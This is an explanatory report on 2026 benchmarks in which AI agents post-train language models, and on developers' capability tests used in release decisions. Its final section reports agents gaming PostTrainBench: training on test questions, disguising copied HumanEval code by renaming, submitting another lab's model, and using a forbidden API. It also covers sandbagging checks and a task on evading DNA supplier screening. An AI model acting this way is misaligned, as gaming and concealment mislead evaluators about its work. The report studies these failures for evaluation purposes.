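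Some of TrainExplorer's lead may come from luck in choosing its final model. It keeps the version with the highest score on the target benchmark, then scores that version three more times on the full test and reports the average. Repeating the test reduces noise, but the questions are the same ones it used to choose the version. During one AIME run, its best score reached 33.3%, while its highest final AIME score for any of the four base models was 26.7%. Claude Code can also use the benchmark to pick its best version, so the comparison is unfair only if TrainExplorer tests more versions.

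### Later scores

The version of *PostTrainBench* presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. The leading scores rose further on version 1.1 of the official leaderboard ("Copied test data and swapped models" explains the changes in versions 1.1 and 1.2). The table shows six version 1.1 entries as *TrainExplorer* reproduces them, along with TrainExplorer's own result. The last column excludes BFCL and rescales the other weights to sum to 1.

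| Scaffold | Language model | Score | BFCL alone | Score without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrainExplorer (not an official entry) | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% | 92.0% | 35% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% | 94.4% | 32% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 47.1% | 32% |
| Claude Code | Kimi K3 | 32.0% | 9.7% | 34% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 | 31.7% | 47.9% | 30% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6% | 76.9% | 25% |
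| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 56.1% | 25% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 66% of the gap between the base and official models, compared with 36% for Opus 4.6 in March. Its score is above the 30% that the researchers expected from formatting alone. But its lead over the other official entries depends on BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Without BFCL, Kimi K3 would be about two points ahead of it, and Opus 4.8 would be level with it.

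BFCL has this much influence because its results are close to all or nothing. Opus 4.8 averaged 91% on BFCL when it trained Qwen3-1.7B, but 0% with Qwen3-4B, the same as the base model's score. GLM-5.2 in Claude Code averaged 94% with one base model and between 31% and 35% with the other three, which is about what one success and two failures would average. A run can end with the base score because the agent submitted no working model, made the model worse or broke the rules. A low BFCL average may therefore mean that an agent sometimes fails completely or cheats, rather than that it is bad at teaching function calling.

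Developers can also improve an agent by training the language model that runs it. *RSI-Dojo* turned published datasets and existing evaluations into 281 practice tasks in post-training. The researchers had leading models attempt the tasks, discarded attempts that involved cheating or failed to improve the model being trained, and fine-tuned two open models on records of the rest. The larger one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, rose from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench, ahead of GPT-5.5 in the same tests. The researchers had downloaded useful datasets in advance, including some that earlier agents had found, which made the task easier for every model they tested. Even so, a test of the original Qwen model would have underestimated what it could do after fine-tuning on 324 recorded sessions.

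## Training data chosen by agents and scored on unseen tests: ParetoRSI-Gym

A good result on PostTrainBench may come from good data, a good training method, reliable code or many tries at the test questions. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the training method, lets the agent choose the data, and scores the trained model on questions the agent never sees.

RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better successor. A Pareto improvement makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. In ParetoRSI-Gym, the agent tries to improve a model in five subjects at once (mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code) without making it worse in any of them.

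### What the agent controls

Each run starts from one of three base models: Qwen3-4B, Ministral-3-3B from Mistral, or Olmo-3-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. Over five rounds, the agent picks training examples from Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets, and a fixed program fine-tunes the model on them. The agent can also rewrite examples or add its own.

The agent chooses a few training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of extra weights that LoRA trains, and which checkpoint (saved version of the model) to train next. Everything else is the same for every agent: the tools, the training code, the limits on tokens and examples, and the training method, which is supervised fine-tuning with one pass over the data.

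The score therefore covers less than PostTrainBench's. A crashed training script can't make an agent fail, and the agent can't submit someone else's instruction-tuned model to succeed. It also can't use reinforcement learning, so an agent with a low score might have succeeded with a free choice of method. The score still depends on more than data selection, because a badly chosen learning rate or checkpoint can lower it even when the data is good.

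### One round

In one run, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol was training Olmo. After the first round, Olmo's proxy score had risen by 10.4 points in code but fallen by 23.8 in mathematics and 4.7 in medicine. At the start of round 2, the agent read these results and nine notes it had written about which data seemed to help.

The agent wrote a plan with four actions and the gains it expected from them. It then ran one web search and one Hugging Face query to find sources, and downloaded 17,100 examples. Software rejected any example that shared a run of 13 words with a proxy or held-out question. The agent selected 25,908 examples from everything it had collected so far. It set a low learning rate and went back to the base model, discarding the round 1 checkpoint.

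The fixed program then trained the model and scored it on the proxy questions. The agent added ten notes and retired two. For each new note, the agent has to cite the score changes that support it or label it as an untested belief. The software checks any cited changes against the records.

The agent did not open any full examples during this round. The same was true of 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged. The download tool shows short previews, so the agents had some basis for choosing data, but they could easily have missed wrong or badly formatted answers.

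### What the held-out tests can detect

The evaluators run the held-out tests only after the last round. If a model's proxy score has risen but its held-out score has not, the agent has probably fitted the model to the proxy questions. The rise could also be due to chance, since each proxy test has only 150 to 200 questions. If both scores have risen, the model has improved on more than the questions used for feedback.

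How much more the held-out score shows than the proxy score depends on how different the two tests are. In four of the five subjects, they are separate sets of questions from one benchmark: MATH-500 for mathematics, GPQA for science, MedBullets for medicine and part of SuperGPQA for finance. Only code uses two benchmarks, MBPP+ and HumanEval+, and both ask for short Python functions. The held-out tests can help detect whether a model has memorised the proxy questions, but they can't show whether a model that improved on MedBullets would do better on a different medical exam.

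They also can't separate knowledge from format. In four subjects, the proxy and held-out tests come from the same benchmark, so a model that learns the answer format will gain on both, even though Wang and colleagues warn the agent in its instructions that teaching the proxy test's format will gain nothing on the held-out test. Format accounts for part of the largest relative gain in the experiment. Claude Code raised Ministral's held-out medical score from 23.7% to 38.5%, a relative gain of 63%, but the base model had often failed to end its answer with an option letter.

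Based on a plot of Codex training Qwen, Wang and colleagues report that proxy and held-out scores rose together. In code, the plotted held-out gain reaches 11 points while the proxy gain stays within 3 points. That held-out gain was not typical even for Codex training Qwen. Averaged over three training seeds, the checkpoint with the best proxy score scored 1.2 points lower than the base model on held-out code.

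A task in *Singularity-Bench* (2026) has a more demanding held-out test. The agent uses reinforcement learning to train a model to work at a command line, and can check its progress on 73 tasks from the same collection as the training data. The final score also includes 100 tasks the agent never sees, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a separate benchmark of faults in real software.

### Gains in points and in percentages

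The main experiment compared three agents. The table shows their held-out results, averaged over the three base models and five subjects, using the checkpoint from each run with the highest average proxy score.

| Agent | Average change in points | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | +2.3 | +9.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | +0.6 | +3.1% |
| CheetahClaw (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | −0.3 | +2.9% |

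CheetahClaw, an open-source scaffold, made the models slightly worse when change is measured in points, but better when it is measured relative to the starting score. Relative change, which Agent4Sci uses, divides the gain by the starting score, so each point counts for more when that score is low. When CheetahClaw trained Qwen, mathematics fell from 65.3% to 56.7% and finance rose from 24.5% to 28.6%. The changes in points are −8.7 and +4.1, which average −2.3. The relative changes are −13.3% and +16.9%, which average +1.8%. The average in points is easier to interpret because it is the number of additional questions per hundred the model gets right when each subject counts equally.

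The gains behind both averages were uneven. Claude Code gained 5.3 points on Ministral, 1.7 on Qwen and roughly nothing on Olmo. Two of its fifteen results, medicine and code on Ministral, a weak model, account for about four fifths of its average gain by either measure. Some of the medical gain came from format.

### The losses in mathematics

All nine combinations of agent and base model produced a final model that was worse at mathematics than the base model. Claude Code's final version of Qwen lost 6.7 points. CheetahClaw's versions of Olmo lost at least 16 points in every round.

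One run by Claude Code on Olmo suggests why. In the first round, the agent kept only mathematics examples with short solutions, since more of them fit within the token limit. Olmo gets more problems right when it writes long solutions, and training on short ones cut its score by 20.1 points. In the second round, the agent went back to the base model and trained it on long solutions, using a seventh as many examples and the same settings. The score rose above where it had started.

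A comparison with human selection also suggests that the choice of data was the problem. An agent searched for datasets as usual, but a person reviewed the examples and chose which to use, under the same token limit and with the same training program. Ministral's mathematics score rose from 38.9% to 65.7% with the human-selected data, but fell to 34.6% with Claude Code's selection. The fixed training method therefore allowed a large gain.

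The person did not do better in every subject. Ministral's science score fell from 27.7% to 19.7%, and Olmo's mathematics score fell by 3 points. Averaged over the five subjects, human selection scored 6.9 points higher than the best agent on Ministral and 1.0 higher on Olmo, but 0.3 lower on Qwen. The person may also have spent longer choosing data than the agents, which had about 30 minutes per round.

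### Choosing a checkpoint

A run produces five checkpoints, and the result depends on which one the evaluator scores. Wang and colleagues report three versions of the result. "Final" uses the checkpoint from the last round, and "best by proxy" uses the one with the highest average proxy score. "Best per subject" takes each subject's highest held-out score from any round. The table shows all three for Claude Code on Qwen.

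| Subject | Base model | Final | Best by proxy | Best per subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 58.7% | 61.0% | 62.1% |
| Science | 31.9% | 30.1% | 33.3% | 35.4% |
| Medicine | 39.4% | 40.8% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| Finance | 24.5% | 22.7% | 24.5% | 26.2% |
| Code | 65.0% | 70.5% | 71.9% | 72.1% |
| Average | 45.2% | 44.5% | 46.9% | 48.0% |

An evaluator who scored only the final checkpoint would conclude that the agent had made Qwen slightly worse, but the checkpoint with the best proxy score shows a gain of 1.7 points. Choosing by proxy score is fair because the agent has those scores during the run and could have submitted that checkpoint.

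The five scores in the last column may come from five different checkpoints, so the column does not describe a model that anyone could deploy. Someone who ran a separate model for each subject would still need the held-out results to choose the models.

It is also biased upwards. In 43 of 45 cases (nine combinations of agent and base model, times five subjects), a checkpoint from another round scored higher than the one chosen by proxy, by 2.0 points on average. Wang and colleagues treat this as the cost of having to submit one model for all five subjects. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true score. If five equally good checkpoints had scores that varied independently with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest would on average be $1.16\,\sigma$ above the true score. A $\sigma$ of 1.7 points would produce the whole 2-point difference, and the paper reports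 standard deviations across seeds that are mostly between one and three points.

Later rounds often undid earlier gains. In 24 of the 45 cases, the final checkpoint had a lower held-out score than the one chosen by proxy. The score could have fallen in only 35 of these cases, because in two of the nine combinations the final checkpoint was also the one chosen by proxy. One run by Claude Code on Ministral shows how this can happen. The figures are changes in held-out score from the base model, in points.

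| Round | Trained from | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base model | +3.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 | +3.2 | +10.0 |
| 2 | Round 1 | +3.8 | +2.5 | −7.8 | −0.4 | +11.8 |
| 3 | Round 1 | +1.8 | +1.0 | +17.4 | +2.4 | +14.4 |
| 4 | Round 3 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +16.7 | +2.0 | +12.1 |
| 5 | Base model | −1.8 | −0.5 | +11.3 | +3.0 | +11.3 |

Round 2 made the model worse at medicine, so the agent returned to the round 1 checkpoint and rebuilt the medical data. Round 3 improved results in every subject, although only the gains in medicine and code were clearly larger than chance. Round 3 also had the best proxy score, but the agent kept going, and the final checkpoint was worse than the round 3 checkpoint in every subject except finance.

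### One model in three scaffolds

The three agents differ in both language model and scaffold, so the main results can't show which matters more. Wang and colleagues also ran one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in all three scaffolds to train Qwen. The average gain was 4.3 points with Codex, 2.6 with Claude Code and 0.2 with CheetahClaw.

Each figure comes from a single run, which is weak evidence for ranking the scaffolds. Codex's lead also depends heavily on code, where its 13.2-point gain added 2.6 points to its average. In the main experiment, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of only 0.3 points over three seeds on the same base model. So the Codex scaffold does not reliably produce large gains, and repeating the comparison might rank the three differently.

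The agents had persistent preferences for certain datasets. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between two runs as the number of datasets used in both, divided by the number used in either. The overlap averaged 0.24 between runs by the same agent and 0.07 between runs by different agents. An agent's runs did not overlap more when they trained the same base model, which suggests that the agents were not adapting their choice of data to the model.

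### Other benchmarks of data work

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also fixes the training program, but the agent works on one benchmark at a time, for up to 16 hours. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 raised a Qwen model from 12% to 46% on SWE-bench Verified. However, the agent picks its checkpoint using the same tasks that decide the final score, and rerunning those tasks could change the result considerably. One checkpoint scored 64% on GPQA when the agent chose it and 52% in the official test.

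Meng and colleagues emphasise that of 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended lower and five only matched it. None could have ended higher, because the final score would then have been the best, so the lack of improvement isn't evidence that agents can't learn from feedback. It is more informative that the last attempt was the best, or tied for best, in six of the 24 runs. The median run had 4.5 attempts, so this is roughly what attempts in a random order would produce.

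In a separate trial, an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to improve that same model on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software tasks. None of its checkpoints matched the original model's 33%. The best scored 22% and came from a test in which the agent trained the model for one step on one tiny example, which should have left it almost unchanged. Meng and colleagues suggest that the agent failed to find good training data. But because even this checkpoint scored well below the original, some of the loss probably came from chance or from the way the system trains and runs its checkpoints.

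*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) narrows the agent's choice further. In its benchmark, Curation-Bench, agents mostly select 10,000 examples from a fixed pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. Claude Code's best selection in ten attempts averaged 33.7, compared with 32.5 for the best of ten random selections and 37.1 for the whole pool. An existing selection method called LESS scored 33.6 with about as much computing as the agent's ten attempts. Curation-Bench has no equivalent of ParetoRSI-Gym's held-out score, because it reports the agent's best score on tests whose results the agent sees after each attempt.

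The agents mostly adjusted one strategy, as in PostTrainBench. Kang and colleagues found that offering Claude Code a list of alternatives or a set of research papers did not raise its best score. Requiring it to adapt a published method on every attempt raised the best score from 34.0 to 34.9, but the average rose only from 33.7 to 34.0, and one run reached 32.6.

An evaluation can also judge training data without training a model. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write one new practice task for a particular model, based on records of that model's earlier attempts at a similar task. The new task must be valid and original, and the model must solve it in one to four of six attempts. With 45 minutes per task, no agent scored above 20 out of 100, mainly because 75–85% of the tasks were too easy or too hard. This design avoids the cost and noise of a training run,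 but it doesn't test whether the accepted tasks would improve the model.

*Agent² RL-Bench* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent much more freedom by letting it build the whole training process, including reinforcement learning in which the model practises by interacting with an environment. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, one agent raised a model's score from 6.0 to 93.3 by fine-tuning the model on examples and then using reinforcement learning. ALFWorld was the only one of the six tasks on which this kind of reinforcement learning gave the best final result. An agent in ParetoRSI-Gym could do the fine-tuning but not the reinforcement learning.

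## Tests that developers use in release decisions

AI developers run their own build tests when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and link them to a response. Depending on the framework, a model with such a capability needs particular safeguards, or the company reassesses the risk with its safeguards in place.

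According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry guide, developers often use bottleneck assessments, which check whether a model has a skill that experts think a serious threat would require. Most tests that score what an agent builds work this way. For example, a model that can't make training code run faster probably can't do an AI researcher's job.

A developer may rule out one danger from a model but not another. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. It did rule out the danger for AI research, partly because the model scored low on build tests.

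### The training-code task

In May 2025, Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4 could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model with that ability might speed up AI progress so much that existing ways of assessing and reducing risk would stop working.

In one test, the agent gets a program that trains a small language model without a GPU and has to make it run faster. The score is the old running time divided by the new one. An expert's version reaches 4×, which Anthropic estimates would take a skilled person four to eight hours. Opus 4 averaged 2.99×, below the 4× threshold. Six months later, Opus 4.5 reached 16.5×. Opus 4.6 reached 34× in February 2026, and Anthropic reported 51.9× for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

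A 4× speed-up leaves 25% of the original running time, 34× leaves 2.9% and 52× leaves 1.9%. The later improvements save little time but may be much harder to find, so Mythos Preview's 52× does not mean that it did thirteen times as much work as the expert, who reached 4×. Without a human reference near 52×, the score cannot be converted into hours of work.

The threshold also applies to the average, although some of Opus 4's runs beat 4×. On a set of biology questions in the same card, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 but scored 0.81 when evaluators took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average there because an attacker could not tell which answers were right. But anyone can time a program and keep the fastest version, so by the same reasoning the best run is the better measure for the training task. By that measure, Opus 4 had already matched the expert in May 2025.

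### Other build tasks and their human references

The training task is part of a suite in which the agent writes or trains something that the evaluators then measure. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small routine that does much of the computation in machine learning. Another is to write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, which is a program that translates code in that language into a form a computer can run. In others, the agent trains a forecasting model or a controller for a four-legged robot, or builds a scaffold that helps a weaker language model play a text-based game. The training-program figures below are averages, and most of the others come from the best run.

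| Task and measure | Human reference | Opus 4 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training program, speed-up | 4× (4–8 hours) | 2.99× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Kernel, speed-up | 300× (40 hours) | 73× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting, error (lower is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 6.15 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Robot controller, score divided by threshold | 1 (4 hours) | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.57 |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 90% (40 hours) | 9.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
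| Scaffold for a weaker model, score | 0.9 (8 hours) | 0.63 | 0.98 | Not reported |

The hours are Anthropic's estimates. For the kernel, it estimates that a 4× speed-up takes about one hour, a 200× speed-up eight hours and a 300× speed-up forty. Going from 200× to 300× therefore takes four times as long as reaching 200×, which is another reason not to treat the size of a speed-up as a measure of the work involved.

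The kernel score also depended heavily on the scaffold. Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard scaffold, below the eight-hour mark, and 427× with an experimental one, above the forty-hour mark. Anthropic concluded that its tools, as well as the model's ability, had been limiting the score.

Mythos Preview still falls short on the compiler task, but Anthropic accepted that the suite no longer provided evidence that its models were below the thresholds of concern. That failure would rule out the danger if a dangerous system needed every skill in the suite, but Anthropic did not make this argument, and AI researchers rarely write compilers for unfamiliar languages.

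### After models pass the thresholds

Failing one of these tests can rule out a capability, but passing doesn't show that a model has it. For example, an AI researcher should be able to speed up training code, but a model that can do so may still be unable to plan a project or notice a wrong result. Once every new model passes, the test is of almost no use for the release decision it was built for.

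For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which 16 technical staff judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolds and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could do so already. Anthropic contacted the five more optimistic respondents and found that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do it. Anthropic describes no follow-up with the other 11, so if any of them had underestimated the model, the error would have gone uncorrected.

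The company surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and did not question them further. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolds.

By then, Anthropic had also changed the capability in question. Under its new policy, it considers whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace. Both would require much more than doing one entry-level job. Anthropic says a separate threshold, for models with opportunities for serious sabotage, is similar in spirit to the old one. It judged that Mythos Preview met that separate threshold.

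Anthropic measures the pace of progress by combining hundreds of benchmarks into one capability index and comparing the index's recent slope with its earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the recent period began, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling of the pace from the index alone. Anthropic argues that human research caused the acceleration. The researchers behind the main advances said that the models available at the time had not helped much. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Outside reviewers received more detail about the advances than the public did.

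In September 2026, Anthropic did not run the research suite on Claude Mythos 5.1. It relied on its staff's experience with the model, the capability index, and internal measures that are partly redacted in its public risk report. It found no sustained doubling caused by AI, though its August risk report had noted early signs of possible acceleration. These methods come closer to the real question than a kernel test does, but they give outsiders much less to check.

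Developers can also judge a new model by comparing it with an older one. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview. The company also judged Opus 5's AI research abilities comparable to those of Mythos 5. This saves work, but a mistake in assessing the older model carries over to the assessment of the newer one.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers usually respond to saturated benchmarks by writing harder ones. For AI research, the next human baseline would probably have to cover weeks of expert work, which is expensive to collect.

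### Exploits as evidence of danger

A high score can also be direct evidence that a model is dangerous. OpenAI (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework. Some of the published evidence comes from tests in which the model writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.

On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Both models might have seen some of the benchmark's security flaws in training, so OpenAI built another version from flaws at most three months old. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of the drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

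A high score shows that a model is at least that capable, so evaluators mainly have to check the score for contamination, cheating and faulty grading. OpenAI ran these tests without its usual safeguards, then released a version of the model that refuses to write exploits.

### Biology tests and ABC-Bench

Anthropic and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, test whether a model can build a predictor from a small set of unpublished laboratory measurements. The grade is the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measured values on held-out data. The correlation is 1 if the predictor ranks every item correctly and close to 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the true one. They also grade new designs that the model proposes.

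Dyno has given the same test to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. They had two to three hours to complete it. Each model gets two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens, and makes eight attempts. Anthropic compares the model's average score with two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the top human score. Mythos Preview passed the first threshold on both grades but not the second, and its prediction score was above the 90th percentile.

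Mythos 5.1 also averaged above the 90th percentile on prediction, and Anthropic reports that one of its attempts beat the best person. An attacker might be able to pick out that attempt by holding back some measurements and testing each predictor on them. This would be less reliable than timing a program, because the data set is small.

Another Dyno test has the model make predictions about a harmless virus used in gene therapy, with no human results for comparison. In one condition, Anthropic gave the model neither a ready-made biological model nor training data. In others, it gave the model one or the other. Only the first condition has a threshold, which is to beat a simple use of the ready-made biological model, and Mythos 5.1 met it. Because the conditions in which the model trained its own predictor have no threshold, the official result largely leaves out how well it can build one.

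*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) covers programs instead of trained models. It tested eight models on three tasks: a routine design step in DNA work, an attempt to get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and a script for a laboratory robot. Each model attempted each task ten times. Software grades each submission against fixed criteria and gives partial credit.

The human baseline came from biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python experience. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Between 9 and 13 people completed each task. The table shows the average scores for people and for five of the models.

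| | DNA design | Supplier checks | Robot script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused at least half) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | Refused all | 0.73 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Every model that produced a score beat the median expert, but the comparison favours the models. Liu and colleagues required the experts to write code, even where they would normally use design software or work by hand, and some submissions failed because of programming mistakes. The researchers also suspect that early feedback would have helped the experts divide their time better. The scores show that agents are good at writing this kind of code, but not that they are better biologists.

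Automatic grading can also underestimate a model. Liu and colleagues tested scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot. A person sent error messages back to the model until each script ran. All three experiments succeeded, a higher success rate than in simulation, where the model did not always check its own work although it had the software to do so.

### What a low score needs behind it

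Anthropic makes a reasonable case for using build tests as early warnings, since they take few resources to repeat, give exact scores and test skills that a more dangerous system would probably need. Scores on the suite improved rapidly before Anthropic thought models could replace its researchers. But the warning was short, because the training score went from below the threshold to four times above it in six months.

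Critics object that a few narrow tasks, run by the company that wants to release the model, can't establish that a danger is absent. How much a low score should reassure anyone depends on how often a capable model would also get one:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{capable}\mid\text{low})}{\Pr(\text{not capable}\mid\text{low})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{capable})}{\Pr(\text{not capable})} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{low}\mid\text{capable})}{\Pr(\text{low}\mid\text{not capable})}.$$

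Suppose a model without the capability scores low 90% of the time. If a capable model scores low 10% of the time, a low score divides the odds that the model is capable by nine. If flaws in the test make a capable model score low half the time, a low score divides those odds by only 1.8.

Weak elicitation is one such flaw. On another set of research tasks in May 2025, Opus 4 scored 0.36 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.44. Anthropic suggested that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts and settings for the older model. Opus 4 was well below the 0.6 threshold, but the comparison shows that the test had not measured Opus 4's best performance. To support a claim that a model can't do something, evaluators need to tune the scaffold for that model, allow at least the budget an attacker would have, and count the best run whenever an attacker could recognise it.

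A model's refusal can also be mistaken for inability. Liu and colleagues left refusals out of the averages, so *ABC-Bench* provides no evidence about whether Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 could get past supplier checks. Counting the refusals as zeros would have made both models look incapable. Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on model versions trained without the usual safeguards, though even these occasionally refuse.

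Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check 1,000 randomly chosen evaluation transcripts for sandbagging and refusals. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objects that this method relies on Opus 4.6 revealing its intention in its visible reasoning, and he expects it to fail when it matters most.

These tests also need an accurate grader. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets on the supplier-check test. Anthropic plans to drop the test and warns that its automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept ones that would not. A low score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

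Even a sound test supports the claim that a model can't do something dangerous only if the danger requires the skill the test measures (see "Why evaluators score what an agent builds"). The definition of the danger also has to stay fixed, or a developer could keep the same verdict by raising the threshold. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accuses Anthropic of doing this for novel biological weapons. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help an attacker, but now it has to substitute for scarce expertise. Anthropic had said in April that, read literally, the old wording already covered many models, because they make expert teams more productive. That is a good reason to clarify the threshold, but the new threshold is still harder to meet.

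Outside testing reduces the problem of companies grading themselves, provided the testers have enough time. One outside group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. Anthropic reports that the model missed the fifth because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested too few hypotheses, drew overconfident conclusions and had limited time. Anthropic treats the result as a lower bound because the time limit was severe.

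## Copied test data and swapped models: checking that a score was earned

A trained model's high score doesn't show how the agent got it. The model may have memorised the test questions, in which case it will do worse on others. The agent may have submitted a model that someone else trained, or changed the script that calculates the score. A reviewer can spot a borrowed chess library by reading an engine's source code, but can't detect any of these problems by inspecting a model's weights.

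PostTrainBench provides the most detailed public evidence. Its rules forbid agents from training on the test questions or answers, changing the scoring script, or submitting anything but a fine-tuned version of the assigned base model.

### What the audit found

*PostTrainBench* reports that its judge, an agent that reads each run's code, raised 23 contamination flags across five agents added later in the study. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 in 84 runs, and GPT-5.3 Codex received only one substantive flag. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none, but if its runs were independent, that result is still consistent with a true flag rate of up to about 3.5%.

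Eight of Opus 4.6's 12 flags came from HumanEval, the set of Python problems. Opus had only 12 runs on that benchmark, three for each base model, so the judge flagged two thirds of them. The judge flagged none of Opus's SmolLM3 runs, so it flagged eight of the nine HumanEval runs on the other three base models. The researchers suggest that Opus may cheat more on models it considers hard to train, but they did not test this.

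Because flagged runs get the base model's score, the audit had a large effect on Opus's result. Opus averaged 24.7% on HumanEval. If its eight flagged runs averaged 12.8%, the usual base score, the other four must have averaged about 48.5%. If all twelve runs had scored that high, Opus's overall score of 23.2% would have been 2.5 points higher, a gain larger than its 1.6-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, three of the four clean runs used SmolLM3, so they are a poor guide to how honest runs on the other models would have scored.

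The evidence that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat is thin. The researchers draw this conclusion because the agent with the highest score also had the most flags, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. Kimi K2.5 scored only 10.3% and broke the rules on four different benchmarks. It had one run per task, so it broke them in at least 4 of 28 runs, or 14%, the same rate as Opus's 12 in 84.

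GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an agent from the earlier part of the study, repeatedly trained three of the four base models on the test questions for BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. The public copy of BFCL stores its test questions in a section labelled "train", and the agent often failed to notice what they were. The same agent trained the Gemma model that beat Google's own version on BFCL, so that result is valid only if the judge was right to clear the run.

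### Kinds of breach

The last column of this table is a judgement about how well each kind of artifact would probably do on new questions, since the researchers did not test this.

| Breach | Example | Likely result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the test | MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times | Most of the gain disappears |
| Relabelling test items as synthetic data | Kimi K2.5 put HumanEval problems among examples it called synthetic | Most of the gain disappears |
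| Writing data from test failures | Opus 4.6 found which BFCL questions its model got wrong and wrote examples to fix those errors | Some of the gain remains |
| Using a contaminated public dataset | Opus 4.6 used a coding collection that contains problems derived from HumanEval | Some of the gain remains |
| Substituting a model | Kimi K2.5 handed in Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B | The model works, but the agent did not train it |
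| Using a forbidden API | GPT-5.1 Codex Max had GPT-4o mini write training examples | Any real gain remains |

Some agents left plain evidence that they had not earned their scores. MiniMax M2.5 wrote a comment in its code about repeating the data "to overfit to GPQA". Kimi K2.5 wrote that all its fine-tuning attempts had produced garbage, so it would submit the instruction-tuned model. In one case, Opus 4.6 added "_custom" to the names of copied HumanEval functions but left the logic, descriptions and tests unchanged. The researchers read this as an attempt to hide the copying.

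The agents had a key to OpenAI's API, which lets programs send requests to the company's models, because a language model grades two of the benchmarks. The rules allowed them to use the key only for grading. About two and a half hours into its run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to use the API to create data. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts at training, it used it for that anyway. The researchers think the rule had probably dropped out of the text still available to the model.

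Writing training data based on test failures is the hardest case to classify. Engineers routinely study what a model gets wrong and collect more examples like it. This is a problem in PostTrainBench because the agent practises on the same questions that decide its final score. With separate practice questions, as in ParetoRSI-Gym, the same behaviour would be ordinary engineering.

### Written rules and language-model judges

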